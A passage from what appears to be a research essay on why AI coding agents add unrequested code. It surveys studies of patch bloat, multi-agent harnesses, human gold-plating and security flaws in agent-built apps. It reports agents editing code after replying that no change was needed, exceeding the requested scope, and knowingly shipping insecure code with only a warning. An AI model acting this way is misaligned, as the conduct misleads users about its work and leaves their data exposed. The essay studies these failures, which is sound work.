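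| Editing despite a refusal | Of the turns where the reply says no change is needed, the share with an edit anyway | 4% (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini) to 36% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Rollback | Elements the agent adds and later removes | 1.5 (GPT-5.5) to 13 (GPT-5.4) per program |
| Reimplementation | Elements that disappear and later return | 0.02 (both Claude models) to 1.32 (GPT-5.4-mini) per program |
| Recurrence | Share of changes that fall on elements already changed in an earlier turn | 4% (Opus 4.8) to about 25% (GPT models) |

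The figure of 31 means that GPT-5.4 changed 3,100 lines over the session for every 100 lines in the original, often changing the same lines repeatedly. It doesn't mean that the program grew to 31 times its size.

The third signal is also less reliable than it looks. Jiang and colleagues found refusals with a keyword search that they had tuned on turns without edits. The contradictions are the roughly 167 flagged turns in which the agent did edit, and some of these may only contain a phrase that sounds like a refusal.

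The results held when the researchers varied the set-up. More reasoning effort led to more rollback and reimplementation, and specific instructions in the style of an experienced developer increased the churn. In large open-source projects the edits were smaller relative to the codebase, but one turn could still change thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether the code still worked.

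Complying with repeated requests for edits is a different fault from adding things nobody asked for. The simulated user asked for every round of edits, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately made that user a worst case. An agent could build a modest choir page on the first request and still ruin it if the organiser kept typing "make it better". That agent needs to get better at declining requests. Another agent might add an unrequested job queue at the start and then sensibly refuse to change the code again, in which case it needs better defaults.

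The direction of the edits is still some evidence of unprompted excess, because the agents mostly added structure when the user hadn't asked for more. A request to refactor can be met by either merging or splitting functions, and the user didn't specify which. On the algorithm problems, GPT-5.5 moved code into new functions or classes 8 times per program and merged it back 0.3 times. Opus 4.8 added 42 elements per program and deleted 7.

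Jiang and colleagues attribute the compliance to sycophancy, which other researchers trace to preference training. But Jiang's team didn't compare models before and after that training, so their experiment can't confirm that it caused the compliance.

### Adding roles to the harness

A harness can automatically ask for the same refactoring ten times, which few people would do. Some harnesses give one model several roles, so that a planner, reviewer or tester prompts the coder for another pass. In the Astropy case from *Adversarial Review*, a single question from a reviewer led to a method nobody had requested.

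In *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Ashrafi (2026) compared six set-ups on the 164 short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. All six had a coder. Some added an analyst to write a plan, a tester to review the code without running it, or a debugger to run the code and repair it if it failed the visible tests. Ashrafi ran each set-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and measured the resulting 1,968 programs.

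The coder alone, the coder with a debugger, and the analyst and coder with a debugger all produced lean code. The analyst and coder without a debugger produced heavier code, as did both set-ups with a tester. Ashrafi puts the gap between the two groups at 50–130%, but it depends on the measure. The heavier group's code had 53–60% more lines and 33–44% more independent paths. Its Halstead volume, which reflects the number and variety of operators and values, was 73–132% higher.

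The extra code brought no gain in accuracy. Every set-up solved between 84% and 92% of the problems, and two of the lean ones tied for the top score under both models. The heavier set-ups also wrote more code on the problems that all six solved, so long, failed attempts don't explain the difference. On a problem that asked for the largest item in a list, GPT-4o-mini wrote two lines in the lean set-ups. In the heavier ones it wrote ten, including a type check, a guard against empty lists and a hand-written loop.

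Ashrafi concludes that planning and reviewing make code longer and that a debugger can shorten it. The claim about the debugger is doubtful, because the debugger only acts when code fails the visible tests. The analyst and coder's ten-line solution was correct, so adding a debugger should have left it unchanged, yet that set-up returned the two-line version. The set-ups may differ in some other way, perhaps in their prompts.

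More recent results also suggest that extra roles don't always add complexity. Kadam added a reviewer with a quality checklist to four newer models, and the average complexity of each function fell for all of them, from 7.7 to 7.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. Splitting a program into more functions can also lower that average, so the programs as a whole weren't necessarily simpler. What the reviewer checks for probably matters more than whether there is a reviewer. Still, Ashrafi's comparison kept the model and the problems the same, so the difference in code size must come from the set-up around the model.

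### Predictions that separate the two explanations

If post-training adds to the habit, models should write more unneeded code after it than before. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares models' work on coding tasks before and after post-training, and reports that the post-trained versions commonly add unneeded code around what was requested. In one example, extra conditional branches made the program fail. This only partly supports the prediction. The post-trained versions had learned from worked examples, so the result isn't evidence that test rewards or preferences add to the habit, and a few extra branches are a much smaller addition than a job queue.

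If this explanation is right, changing the reward should also change the excess, even when the training text stays the same. The experiment at silent forks supports this for extra checks in one small model. Ashrafi's results support a similar prediction about the harness, though they come from old models and very short programs.

If the reward calculation is right, training should also make input checks and fallbacks more common, because they can make a test pass that would otherwise fail. Plug-in layers don't have that effect, so they should appear about as often as before. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with hidden tests full of malformed input and one without. The first copy should write more input checks and fallbacks than the second, but no more plug-in layers.

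Finally, a habit that comes from rewards should persist even when the user says how much is enough, because a pass-or-fail reward is the same either way. This prediction did badly for extra checks, most of which disappeared once models were told how much checking to do. Luo and colleagues put four leading models at points where a smaller model had started to over-check. When the instructions stated how much checking to do, the models chose an unneeded action in 0.6% to 27.2% of samples. When the instructions left it open and running the full test suite was the temptation, they chose an unneeded action in 81–91% of the cases where they tested, checked or submitted anything.

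## Third explanation: builders add what nobody asked for when they lack context

Luo and colleagues' models did less once they had a standard for how much checking was enough. This fits a third explanation, that agents over-build mainly because they lack information about what a project needs. Human programmers were adding unrequested features decades before coding models existed, so part of the cause may be how customers and managers describe the work.

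### Gold-plating before agents

*Software Risk Management* (Boehm, 1991) ranks gold-plating fifth among the ten main sources of risk in software projects. The ranking came from a survey of "several experienced project managers", so it reflects their opinions rather than measured frequencies. The list may date from May 1988, according to lecture notes that reproduce it as *A Prioritized Top-Ten List of Software Risk Items*.

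Boehm thought most of the critical risks came from builders who understood the customer's field poorly or misjudged the size of the job. His remedies for gold-plating were to cut unneeded requirements, build a prototype, compare costs with benefits, and design to a fixed budget. The last two require someone to estimate what each addition would cost.

Protection against failure can also be excessive, even on a satellite. In a worked example, Boehm scores the risks of software for a satellite experiment by multiplying probability by loss, each on a scale of 0 to 10. An error that ends the experiment scores 30–50. Fault-tolerance features that make the software too slow score 28–56, the highest maximum on the list. In his sample plan, Boehm allots ten weeks and $70,000 to finding out how much fault tolerance the software can support.

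The vocabulary has grown since then, and in 2017 Shmueli and Ronen tried to sort it into three overlapping categories. *Icarus' predicament* (Coman and Ronen, 2010) distinguishes overspecification, where the specification goes beyond what the customer needs, from overdesign, where the developers go beyond the specification or those needs. A coding agent given a one-sentence request does both the specifying and the designing, because it first decides what the choir page should do and then how to build it.

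Coman and Ronen also describe a company that won a $42 million contract for a wireless network in Tokyo. The system kept crashing because of a feature meant for future applications, which the contract didn't require and nobody was using yet. The crashes stopped when the company removed it. The case shows that an unused feature can do damage, but Coman and Ronen picked their cases from their own careers to illustrate the problem, so the cases can't show how common it is.

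### How much do people over-build?

Good figures on unneeded features are hard to find. In *Over-Requirement in Software Development*, Shmueli, Fink and Pliskin (2012) put them at more than 30% of developed features, citing Coman and Ronen (2009), *Overdosed management*. But in a 2010 article, Coman and Ronen still called for empirical studies to quantify the waste. They estimated there that more than 25% of development effort adds no value, based on their work with dozens of research and development departments.

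The Standish Group, a firm that studies software projects, is the source of a more famous figure: users rarely or never touch 64% of a product's features. The group's Jim Johnson presented it at the 2002 Extreme Programming conference in Sardinia. *The XP 2002 Conference* (Fowler, 2002) lists him among the main speakers. The setting helped the figure spread because the audience already believed in YAGNI and could cite the figure in support.

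The number comes from four applications. Mountain Goat Software's *Are 64% of Features Really Rarely or Never Used?* reports that the Standish Group, when asked, said four companies had each built one for internal use. Even if each application had hundreds of features, the effective sample size would be closer to four than to hundreds, because features of the same application share a team, a budget and users.

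Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, raised further doubts about the 45% of features that the figure counts as "never" used. The original study isn't available. It is unclear whether "never" means that nobody ever used the feature, and whether the answers came from users, logs or developers guessing about their users.

Usage logs are a better source. Pendo's *Feature Adoption Report* combined anonymized logs from many software products and found that 80% of features in the average product were rarely or never used. Pendo sells tools for analysing product usage, so it benefits when companies worry about unused features, but its report is based on what users did and covers far more than four applications.

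Neither figure measures over-engineering, though. The choir's organiser might delete a singer's details only once a season, but the page still needs a button for it. The job queue is unnecessary, yet it would handle every confirmation email, so a log would show it as one of the busiest parts of the program. Usage data can show that a feature is neglected, but not whether a popular feature needs all the code beneath it.

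So the evidence on human developers supports the modest claim that people often build things their customers don't need. *Software Development Waste* (Wilson, 2021) summarizes a study by Sedano that followed eight projects for almost two and a half years and listed "building the wrong feature or product" as one kind of waste. But the 30%, 64% and 80% figures can't serve as a baseline for judging whether agents over-build more than people do.

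### Experiments on unneeded features

In *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development*, Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2013) gave 75 engineering students a plan for software to control a robot that stacks blocks into three towers. The customer had mentioned 16 possible features. Two course instructors had independently judged five of these unnecessary.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to act as a developer on the project or as a consultant to it. All the students estimated how long the developers would need for each feature. Half of each group also saw how long similar features had taken in the past. The students learned only afterward that the project would last 18 hours, and then chose which features to include.

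| Role | Saw past times | Average estimate for all 16 features | Features kept | Unneeded features kept (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | 17.7 hours | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Developer | Yes | 25.4 hours | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| Consultant | No | 17.8 hours | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| Consultant | Yes | 31.0 hours | 8.4 | 1.1 |

The past times added up to 43.5 hours, so even the students who saw them were too optimistic. Those who didn't see them thought, on average, that all 16 features would fit into the 18 hours. If that were right, they could include unneeded features without leaving out anything else. Seeing the past times cut the number of unneeded features by about a third.

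The role mattered more. Consultants who hadn't seen the past times made almost the same estimates as developers who hadn't seen them, but kept fewer than half as many unneeded features. Shmueli and colleagues suggest that the developers felt some ownership of the features. They didn't measure ownership, though, and the students may instead have believed that a consultant's job is to cut things.

Not knowing the customer's needs explains little of this result. Ten other students from the same course judged the features without having to plan the project. On average, seven of them called each of the five unneeded features unnecessary, compared with 1.3 for each of the other features. If the developers were like these classmates, they could mostly tell which features the robot didn't need, but kept them anyway. The information that did help the developers was about cost.

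Other experiments tested attachment directly. People tend to overvalue things they own (the endowment effect) and things they have assembled themselves (the IKEA effect). In a 2012 experiment, Shmueli and colleagues had 212 students rate the features of a remote-banking system, write a specification for a nice-to-have feature, and then rate that feature again. That feature's average rating rose from 70.8 to 78.1 out of 100.

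Every student in that experiment specified the feature, so part of the rise may have come from thinking about it longer or understanding it better. Giving students 30 minutes instead of 10 made no difference overall, and neither did giving them more freedom. *Explaining over-requirement in software development projects* (2015) reports the same kind of effect in an experiment of similar size and design, so the two may not be independent evidence.

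*The Dark Side of Emotional Involvement in Software Development* (Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink, 2016) added a comparison. 84 students ranked nine banking features, including an itemized expense report that the system didn't need. They then did three tasks: taking responsibility for a feature, specifying it, and putting its scrambled pseudo-code in order. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned each student either the expense report or a display of the account balance. Afterwards, the students ranked all nine features again.

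Among students who had worked on the expense report in at least one task, its typical rank rose from seventh to fourth, but its average rank improved by only about three-quarters of a place.

The effects of the individual tasks are even less certain. Students who assembled the code for the expense report moved it up by 0.66 of a place, and those who assembled the code for the other feature moved it up by 0.57. Shmueli and colleagues report that only the first change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two changes differed. Many students in the second group had worked on the expense report in another task, which could have hidden a real effect. The ten students who never worked on it moved it down slightly, but ten is a very small group.

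I would therefore put more weight on the robot experiment. Casting people as the builders cut their willingness to leave things out by about half, and showing them the cost partly restored it.

### Taking on too much at a large company

*Are You Biting Off More Than You Can Chew?* (Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell, 2012) studied a company of about 5,000 people where, unlike in the students' work on paper, customers often changed their minds and departments often argued with each other. The company made embedded systems, and a major release of its shared software took about two years and typically added 60–80 features. The researchers interviewed nine employees, then checked the results with a questionnaire to six others.

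The subject was overscoping, which means planning more work than the available people can do. It differs from gold-plating because customers might want every planned feature, but some of the causes overlap. Each of the six questionnaire respondents divided 100 points among the causes by impact. The constant arrival of new requirements got 275 of the 600 points, and an unclear vision of the overall goal came second with 140. Low involvement of the development teams in the early phases got 80.

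The choir has one organiser and one request, so the top cause hardly applies to it, but the second applies much better. Interviewees said that without a clear business strategy, they proposed features from a technological point of view, and then almost everything became "critical". An agent in an empty folder is in a similar position, because it has many techniques available and almost no information about the choir.

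One of the three researchers had worked at the company, and the team listed five suspected causes before the interviews. They added the unclear goal to the list because of what five interviewees told them, which makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for. Still, the study covers one company, and the respondents disagreed by department. Those from the software unit gave the unclear goal 30–60 points each, while the others gave it either 30 or none.

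Developers who knew the goal could still take on too much. One interviewee recalled that the developers approved a lot of proposals because "we really wanted that functionality", and so began to overcommit.

The company was starting to use small mixed teams that included a customer representative, and a single list of priorities. Interviewees said overscoping continued but had become easier to manage. Including a customer representative seems to have helped, although the company introduced several changes at once.

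Human projects are also crudely limited by developer time, but agents mostly aren't. When this company had taken on too much, it ran short of developers and dropped features, sometimes after weeks of work. An agent can finish the choir's queue, cache and role system in one sitting, so it never has to drop any of them.

### Which human causes could an agent share?

Some human causes of gold-plating could have a counterpart in an agent, even though an agent has no career, no colleagues to impress and no free time to lose. The counterpart doesn't have to involve feelings.

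Distance from the customer applies most directly to coding agents. Coman and Ronen describe marketers and engineers who don't know which features will matter and so "spread their bets across all slots in the roulette wheel". The agent is in the same position when the organiser types one sentence. It may even have less information than a human contractor, who would probably notice the size of the village hall and the age of the laptop. But the agent talks to the customer directly, so it can get some of the missing information by asking. How well that works depends partly on whether people can put into words what they know about their own project.

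Like the students in the robot experiment, coding agents have little reason to leave things out. The students had a deadline, but those who thought they could fit everything in had no reason to cut anything. A model trained on pass-or-fail rewards isn't penalised for extra lines. The agent also avoids most of the work those lines create, which comes later, when the organiser has to keep the program running.

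Coman and Ronen also say that people expect each new feature to add the same amount of work, when features actually interfere with one another. They call the growth in work exponential, which is probably too strong, but slower growth would still matter. The small choir page has three parts (the app, the database file and the password), so three pairs of parts can interact, while an over-built version with eight parts has 28 such pairs.

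Customers also underestimate this. Coman and Ronen cite a study by Rust and colleagues in which consumers could choose from 25 features for a digital device, and chose 20 on average. Consumers preferred to buy products with many features, then struggled to use the functions they needed. So if an agent asked the organiser "Would you like reminders, a waiting list and a newsletter?", the organiser might agree to all three and the agent would still build the wrong thing.

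Human developers add options early because they expect the customer to come back wanting more, and because changing a finished system can be slow and embarrassing. An agent doesn't get embarrassed and can often make a later change in minutes, so it has less practical reason to build ahead. But training can still lead a model to add everything that might be needed, because it can't go back and repair an attempt that has failed the hidden tests.

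Professional pride probably affects an agent only indirectly. According to Coman and Ronen, engineers gain self-esteem and the respect of their peers through technical brilliance, and some develop unauthorized features where managers can't see them. Coman and Ronen's examples of wasted effort include a flight simulator hidden in Microsoft Excel. A model has no such peers, but the people who wrote its training text did, and raters who enjoy clever systems could have a similar influence. Pride would therefore act through the training text or the rewards, which the first two explanations already cover.

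Attachment to one's own ideas is the hardest to judge. A model owns nothing, and it normally starts a new conversation without the old one. But within a conversation, its own plan becomes part of the text it continues. If that plan mentions a job queue, later steps are likely to include one, which would look like attachment even if the model had nothing resembling a feeling. Agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiment tended to add far more than they deleted, which is consistent with this but could have many other causes.

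The human experiments would be easy to adapt for agents. Researchers could give an agent the 16 robot features and tell it either that it will build them or that it is advising someone else who will. They could also include the past times in half of the runs. If the agent kept more unneeded features as a builder, it would show the same difference people did, whatever the reason. To test attachment more narrowly, researchers could give an agent the same over-built plan for the choir page in every run, describe it as the agent's own earlier work in some runs and a colleague's in others, and count how much the agent removed.

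Even a close match between how people and agents over-build wouldn't show that they do it for the same reason. A model could have learned to over-build from text written by developers who did, so the human evidence is not fully independent of the training-text explanation.

### When the agent already knows the scale

If the organiser types "40 members, one season" and the agent still builds a queue, the agent is not comparable to an uninformed human builder, because it has been given those facts.

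The agent may still lack some other fact. If it knows only about the choir's 40 members, it could reasonably wonder whether the choir is testing the page for a national federation. Telling it that the page is for "one season" makes that less likely, and adding that "nobody else will ever use this" rules it out. A fair test of the third explanation therefore has to supply every fact that would change the design, including who will maintain the program and what happens if it fails.

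If the agent over-builds even then, it may know that a choir has 40 members but fail to work out that 40 confirmation emails don't need a queue. A second version of the request could spell this out: "With so few emails, the page can send them directly." If the agent over-built when given only the facts but not when given this sentence too, it would have had enough context and used it poorly.

The agent might also draw the right conclusion and still add the queue, because it assumes the addition makes no extra work. The robot experiment suggests a third version that describes this work: "I have to keep this running myself, and every extra program is one more thing I have to restart." Information about the work involved reduced the excess in people but didn't eliminate it. Consultants who had seen the past times still kept an average of 1.1 unneeded features, so if an agent still added a little,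 that wouldn't be unique to machines.

The last version would contain a plain instruction not to build a queue. If the agent built one anyway, more facts about the choir would be unlikely to help, and the cause would have to be in the model's training or its harness.

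## The case that much of the extra code is worth having

All three explanations treat the extra code as a mistake. The case for it is that users often leave out things they need, as the choir's organiser did with the password, and that an unneeded addition takes far less effort than it did when a person had to type it.

### What cheap code changes

Willison estimates that most developers need a full day or more to write a few hundred lines of clean, tested code, so they hesitate to add a test for an unusual input or a screen that helps with debugging. He advises them to prompt an agent for such an addition even when their instinct is that it isn't worth the time. At worst, they check ten minutes later and find that it wasn't worth the tokens.

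Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure would cost a project $200 and a precaution would prevent it. If the precaution takes an hour of a developer's time at $60, it pays for itself only when the failure has more than a 30% chance of happening. If an agent writes it for 50 cents, the threshold falls to 0.25%. But that covers only the writing. If the precaution also takes up $20 worth of somebody's attention over its lifetime, the threshold rises to about 10%, almost all of it because of upkeep.

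Willison's advice is about experiments, which need no maintenance if the developer throws them away. He sets a higher standard for code that stays. Good code handles errors predictably and has tests, and these are part of what agents add, but it is also "simple and minimal". He includes YAGNI ("you aren't gonna need it") in the definition too, because complexity added for changes that may never come often makes code worse. By this standard, the choir page should have clear error messages and a few tests, but no plug-in layer.

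### Protections that users don't ask for

The claim about users has better evidence. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source programs written almost entirely by agents, mainly Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds web apps from a description. They picked 200 at random from the web apps that were live on the internet and used AI auditors to look for security flaws, and two of the researchers confirmed each flaw. They found at least one flaw in 91% of the apps, and 64% had a flaw in access control, which decides who can see or change what.

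Deng and colleagues trace 55.5% of the 1,186 flaws to security rules the user never stated, such as checking permissions on the server. Breaking such a rule often has no visible effect, so a user who tries out the app has no reason to suspect a problem. Another 14.7% came from designs that suited a demonstration, and 4.2% from work the agent had put off and never finished. In one live app, the agent had left a note to add the password check later, and the login let people in without it.

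This sample excluded programs under 500 lines, so the choir page would have been too small for it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a scan of seven early prototypes, some only about 500 lines long, that also found missing login checks and exposed credentials. Seven prototypes and one automatic scanner are weak evidence, and a security hole in a prototype harms nobody until someone enters real data.

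People do enter real data. The security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt examined 34,545 Lovable projects that keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), 7,403 of them sent records containing email addresses to visitors who hadn't logged in. The exposed data included more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and more than 200,000 chat messages. Crissy Field withheld the exact errors, but KIberblick points to a familiar problem with the rules about which records each visitor may read, which were missing or too broad. Some of the addresses were public contacts or test data, so the count isn't a leak rate. The sample also doesn't represent all Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security checks.

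Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar gap. Its founder wrote none of the code. According to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), the security firm Wiz found a database that anyone could read and change, which held private messages, 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Anyone could have taken over any agent's account.

In November 2026, researchers at Claroc found 35,578 apps built with xAI's Grok that anyone could open without signing in. The apps exposed internal data from X and more than 30 other organisations (The Hacker News, *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords*, 2026). The data included 3,784 medical exams, and the apps later went offline (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data*, 2026).

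Many apps have good reason to be public. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable and similar tools, of which about 5,000, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. But Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) adds that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, so people who didn't know about the setting would have left their apps public.

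INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes weak database rules in sites that Lovable generated and rates the problem 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data, but a customer who has never heard of database rules can't do much to meet that responsibility.

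All this shows that users need protections they don't request, but not that agents' extra code supplies them. An agent can evidently write a lot of code and still leave out the password check. Among the audited apps that had any flaws, the median was six. Apps of up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 flaws and those above 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, although the bigger apps had fewer flaws per line.

Deng and colleagues also tested what makes agents add the missing protection. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again, three times for each set-up.

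| Change to the set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None (short, non-expert request) | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness includes a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for good structure did little for security. Detailed instructions made it worse, apparently because the agent followed them more literally and used less of its own judgement. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. The phrase "ready for production" worked best, but Deng and colleagues checked only for the flaw, so an organiser who used the phrase might get a job queue as well as the password.

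### What early structure still costs

In defending YAGNI, Beck gives two disadvantages of building structure before the feature that needs it. The first is lost flexibility. If an agent gives the choir page a plug-in layer for new kinds of sign-up and the choir then wants to sell concert tickets instead, somebody has to work around the layer and eventually remove it. Even if the agent guesses correctly, the choir gives up the chance to decide later with more information, much as an investor who exercises a stock option early gives up the time left on it. The second is that money is spent sooner and the useful feature arrives later.

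The second cost depends on how much the programmer spends early, so it falls when typing code is free, contrary to the claim that neither cost changes. At 8% annual interest, doing $1,000 of work three months too soon costs about $20, while spending $5 on tokens that early costs 10 cents. The delay to other features also shrinks from days to minutes.

The first problem is harder to dismiss. An agent can easily rewrite an unsuitable layer while nothing depends on it. But once the database holds a season's records in the layer's format, the rewrite also has to preserve those records, and a mistake can lose them.

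People often defend early structure by saying that it would be hard to add later. The answer in Beck's essay is that this is just another prediction. That answer works for the plug-in layer but not for the password, because adding a password later can't undo the leak if strangers have already copied the singers' phone numbers. In the part of the essay written without a language model, Beck also calls building structure too soon "as risky as" building it too late.

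### Reading, hosting and changing the code

Even when code is free to generate, it takes time to read. If a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the 200-line choir page takes 40 minutes and a 3,000-line version takes ten hours. The organiser probably can't read code and would have to ask another agent to review it. That would cost little, but the organiser would then be trusting two agents instead of one. Beck also writes that people understand code less well when they didn't write it, which makes every later decision about it harder.

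Somebody also has to keep the program running. Deng and colleagues trace 6.1% of the flaws to work that the agent left to the user without saying so, such as updating outside code that has known security holes. In one case, an app exported its database to backup files, and it was left to the user to keep them out of the project's public repository, but the user uploaded them. Backups are a standard example of something users don't know they need, but in this case they exposed the data.

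Larger programs also have more places that an agent can miss when making a change. In another app, an agent added an access check to a new set of routes (the addresses at which a program accepts requests) but left 11 older routes without it. Incomplete changes of this kind caused 9.3% of the flaws. A choir page with three routes would give an agent fewer chances to make that mistake.

### How agents fare when they build on agents' code

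If extra code makes software harder to change, agents should struggle when they inherit it. Patel, Hou and colleagues tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), applying a method called CodeThread to 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. They deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each task and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the existing tests and didn't already solve the benchmark task. The same model then attempted that task twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human original.

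Across the four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three and equally well in one. Each attempt ran only once, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

Patel and colleagues then looked at 405 pairs in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. The length and complexity of the agent's first version didn't predict which attempt succeeded, but a change in how that version checked its input or handled errors did. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that the attempt on human code was the successful one were 1.83 times as high. Larger follow-on edits to the agent's code were also associated with failure on that code. These factors explained only a small part of the variation, though, and a model judge could trace just 20.6% of the failures to the changed behaviour.

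This result is awkward for defenders of the extra code, because input checks and fallbacks are the sort of code they value. In some of the cases, the agent had added a check that rejected certain input, or its code returned an empty value where the human code would have raised an error. The existing tests still passed, but the next task depended on the original behaviour.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, runs the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Five agent systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. The middle columns of the table show how often a run completed the new task with all earlier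 tests still passing.

| State of the agent's earlier work | Pairs | From developers' code | From agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The penalty came mostly from earlier behaviour that the agent had got wrong or never completed. Agents almost never repaired these failures, partly because they couldn't see the tests. Where the earlier work passed, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Pan and colleagues then removed the few tasks that the earlier work had already solved or that they couldn't check. In the remaining tasks, agents fully succeeded 2.7 points more often when starting from the agent's code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). On the new task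 alone, the interval was −3.8 to +1.6, so a small penalty is still possible.

The two studies don't quite agree, since the agents in CodeThread also passed the existing tests but left worse starting points. Patel and colleagues used older models, and their agents rewrote whole functions, while the median developer change in SWE-Maintain was 17 lines. Tests also miss some behaviour. And models may have seen the human originals in training. Pan and colleagues raise this concern about their own study, and it applies to CodeThread too.

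Neither study found that longer or more complex earlier code made the next task more likely to fail, which weakens the claim that bloat is harmful in itself. But the SWE-Maintain result for extra lines is based on only 36 failures, so it is compatible with a typical increase in surplus lines doing anything from halving the odds of failure to nearly tripling them. The agents were also changing existing projects, so the studies didn't test the effect of adding an unneeded queue or role system. And because agents did all the later work, the results don't show how extra code affects a person who has to read it or keep it running.

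In one case from SWE-Maintain, an agent even built too little. The task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer fixed the whole module, while the agent fixed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests. By the third task, newer code in the project relied on the module-wide fix, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The request was for Python 3 support, so the wider fix wasn't speculative.

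### Protection and generality

The case for extra code is strong when leaving it out would harm people, and much weaker when leaving it out would only mean more work later. Without a password, the choir page publishes 40 people's phone numbers, which nobody can take back. If the agent leaves out a plug-in layer, the organiser may one day have to ask an agent for a second form. Because agents make code easy to produce, the already good case for the password gets stronger, but the second form also becomes easy to add when the choir wants it. How far an agent should lean towards adding protection depends on how the harm from missing protection compares with the harm from unnecessary protection.

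The same code can be worth having in one project and unnecessary in another. A role system can stop a clinic's receptionist from reading medical notes, but the choir page has only one organiser, so it has no other staff whose access needs limiting. A backup also matters more to the clinic, though the choir might still want a private copy of its list.

Input checks need the most care because they can do harm as well as prevent it. A check that stops one singer from overwriting another's entry protects the choir, but one that accepts only the letters A to Z in a surname would reject anyone called O'Brien.

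## How much of what agents add is unneeded

A validation check that rejects the name O'Brien is plainly a mistake, but most of what agents add is harder to judge. Most of the evidence comes from comparing agents' patches with developers' patches.

### Patch size

*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding agent, reported that agents' patches were larger than developers'. It attributed most of the difference to code the agents had written to reproduce the bugs.

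Wang and colleagues compared agents' patches with developers' patches on tasks that models had solved on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where every model ran in the same simple harness. They first deleted new files, non-Python files, and changes to tests from both patches. They then divided the number of characters left in the agent's patch by the number left in the developer's, and called the result the bloat ratio.

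The agents' patches were consistently longer on average than the developers'. For every model, more than 15% of patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developer's. Both measures tended to be higher for newer models, but the average length ratio had little to do with how many tasks a model solved.

An average of ratios gives a lot of weight to tasks with tiny fixes. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines on one task and 100 on another, while an agent changes 10 and 80. The ratios are 5 and 0.8, which average 2.9, even though the agent changed fewer lines in total (90 against 102). The 15% figure avoids this problem because an enormous patch counts no more than one slightly over the limit.

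Wang and colleagues also used two small models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify why the longer patches were longer, allowing several causes per patch.

| Cause | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Verbose code: the same fix in more lines | About 60% |
| Scope creep | 50–65% |
| Defensive code | 20–30% |
| Heavy documentation | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering: new classes, wrappers or options | About 10% |

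Unneeded architecture, which is what most people mean by over-engineering, was the least common cause. The tasks may partly explain this, since a bug fix gives an agent little reason to add a plug-in layer.

The figure for scope creep is probably too high. Under their prompt, the judges had to assume the developer's patch was minimal and optimal, and to count any change to a file or function the developer hadn't touched as scope creep. A bug fix in a different but equally sensible place would therefore have counted as scope creep.

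Some of the longer patches also left things out. When the same two models compared what the patches did, they judged that around 20% of the agents' passing patches lacked something in the developer's version, and that just over 10% changed something unrelated to the task.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared whole patches from 28 systems on the same leaderboard. All 28 changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more. It also touched 13% more files and added 44% more independent paths through the code. The extreme cases came largely from leftover files. The four systems that changed more than ten times as many lines as the developers also most often left test or reproduction files in their patches.

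Systems that repeatedly revised a patch before submitting it averaged 406% more changed lines than developers, compared with 96% for systems that didn't. But typical patches differed only modestly. A random patch from the first group would be larger than a random patch from the second about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The systems also differed in many other ways, so the revising may not have caused the extra length.

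### Undoing one block at a time

Length alone can't show whether the task needed the extra lines. Goel and colleagues tested this by undoing one block of a patch at a time and rerunning the task's tests. They first replayed the agent's recorded edits on the original files, noting which step of the run wrote each line. They discarded a run if the replay didn't exactly match the submitted patch. They then split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, counting each new file as one block, and restored each block before undoing the next.

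In one worked example, the function `parse_date` crashes on an empty string instead of returning `None`. The agent's patch has four blocks.
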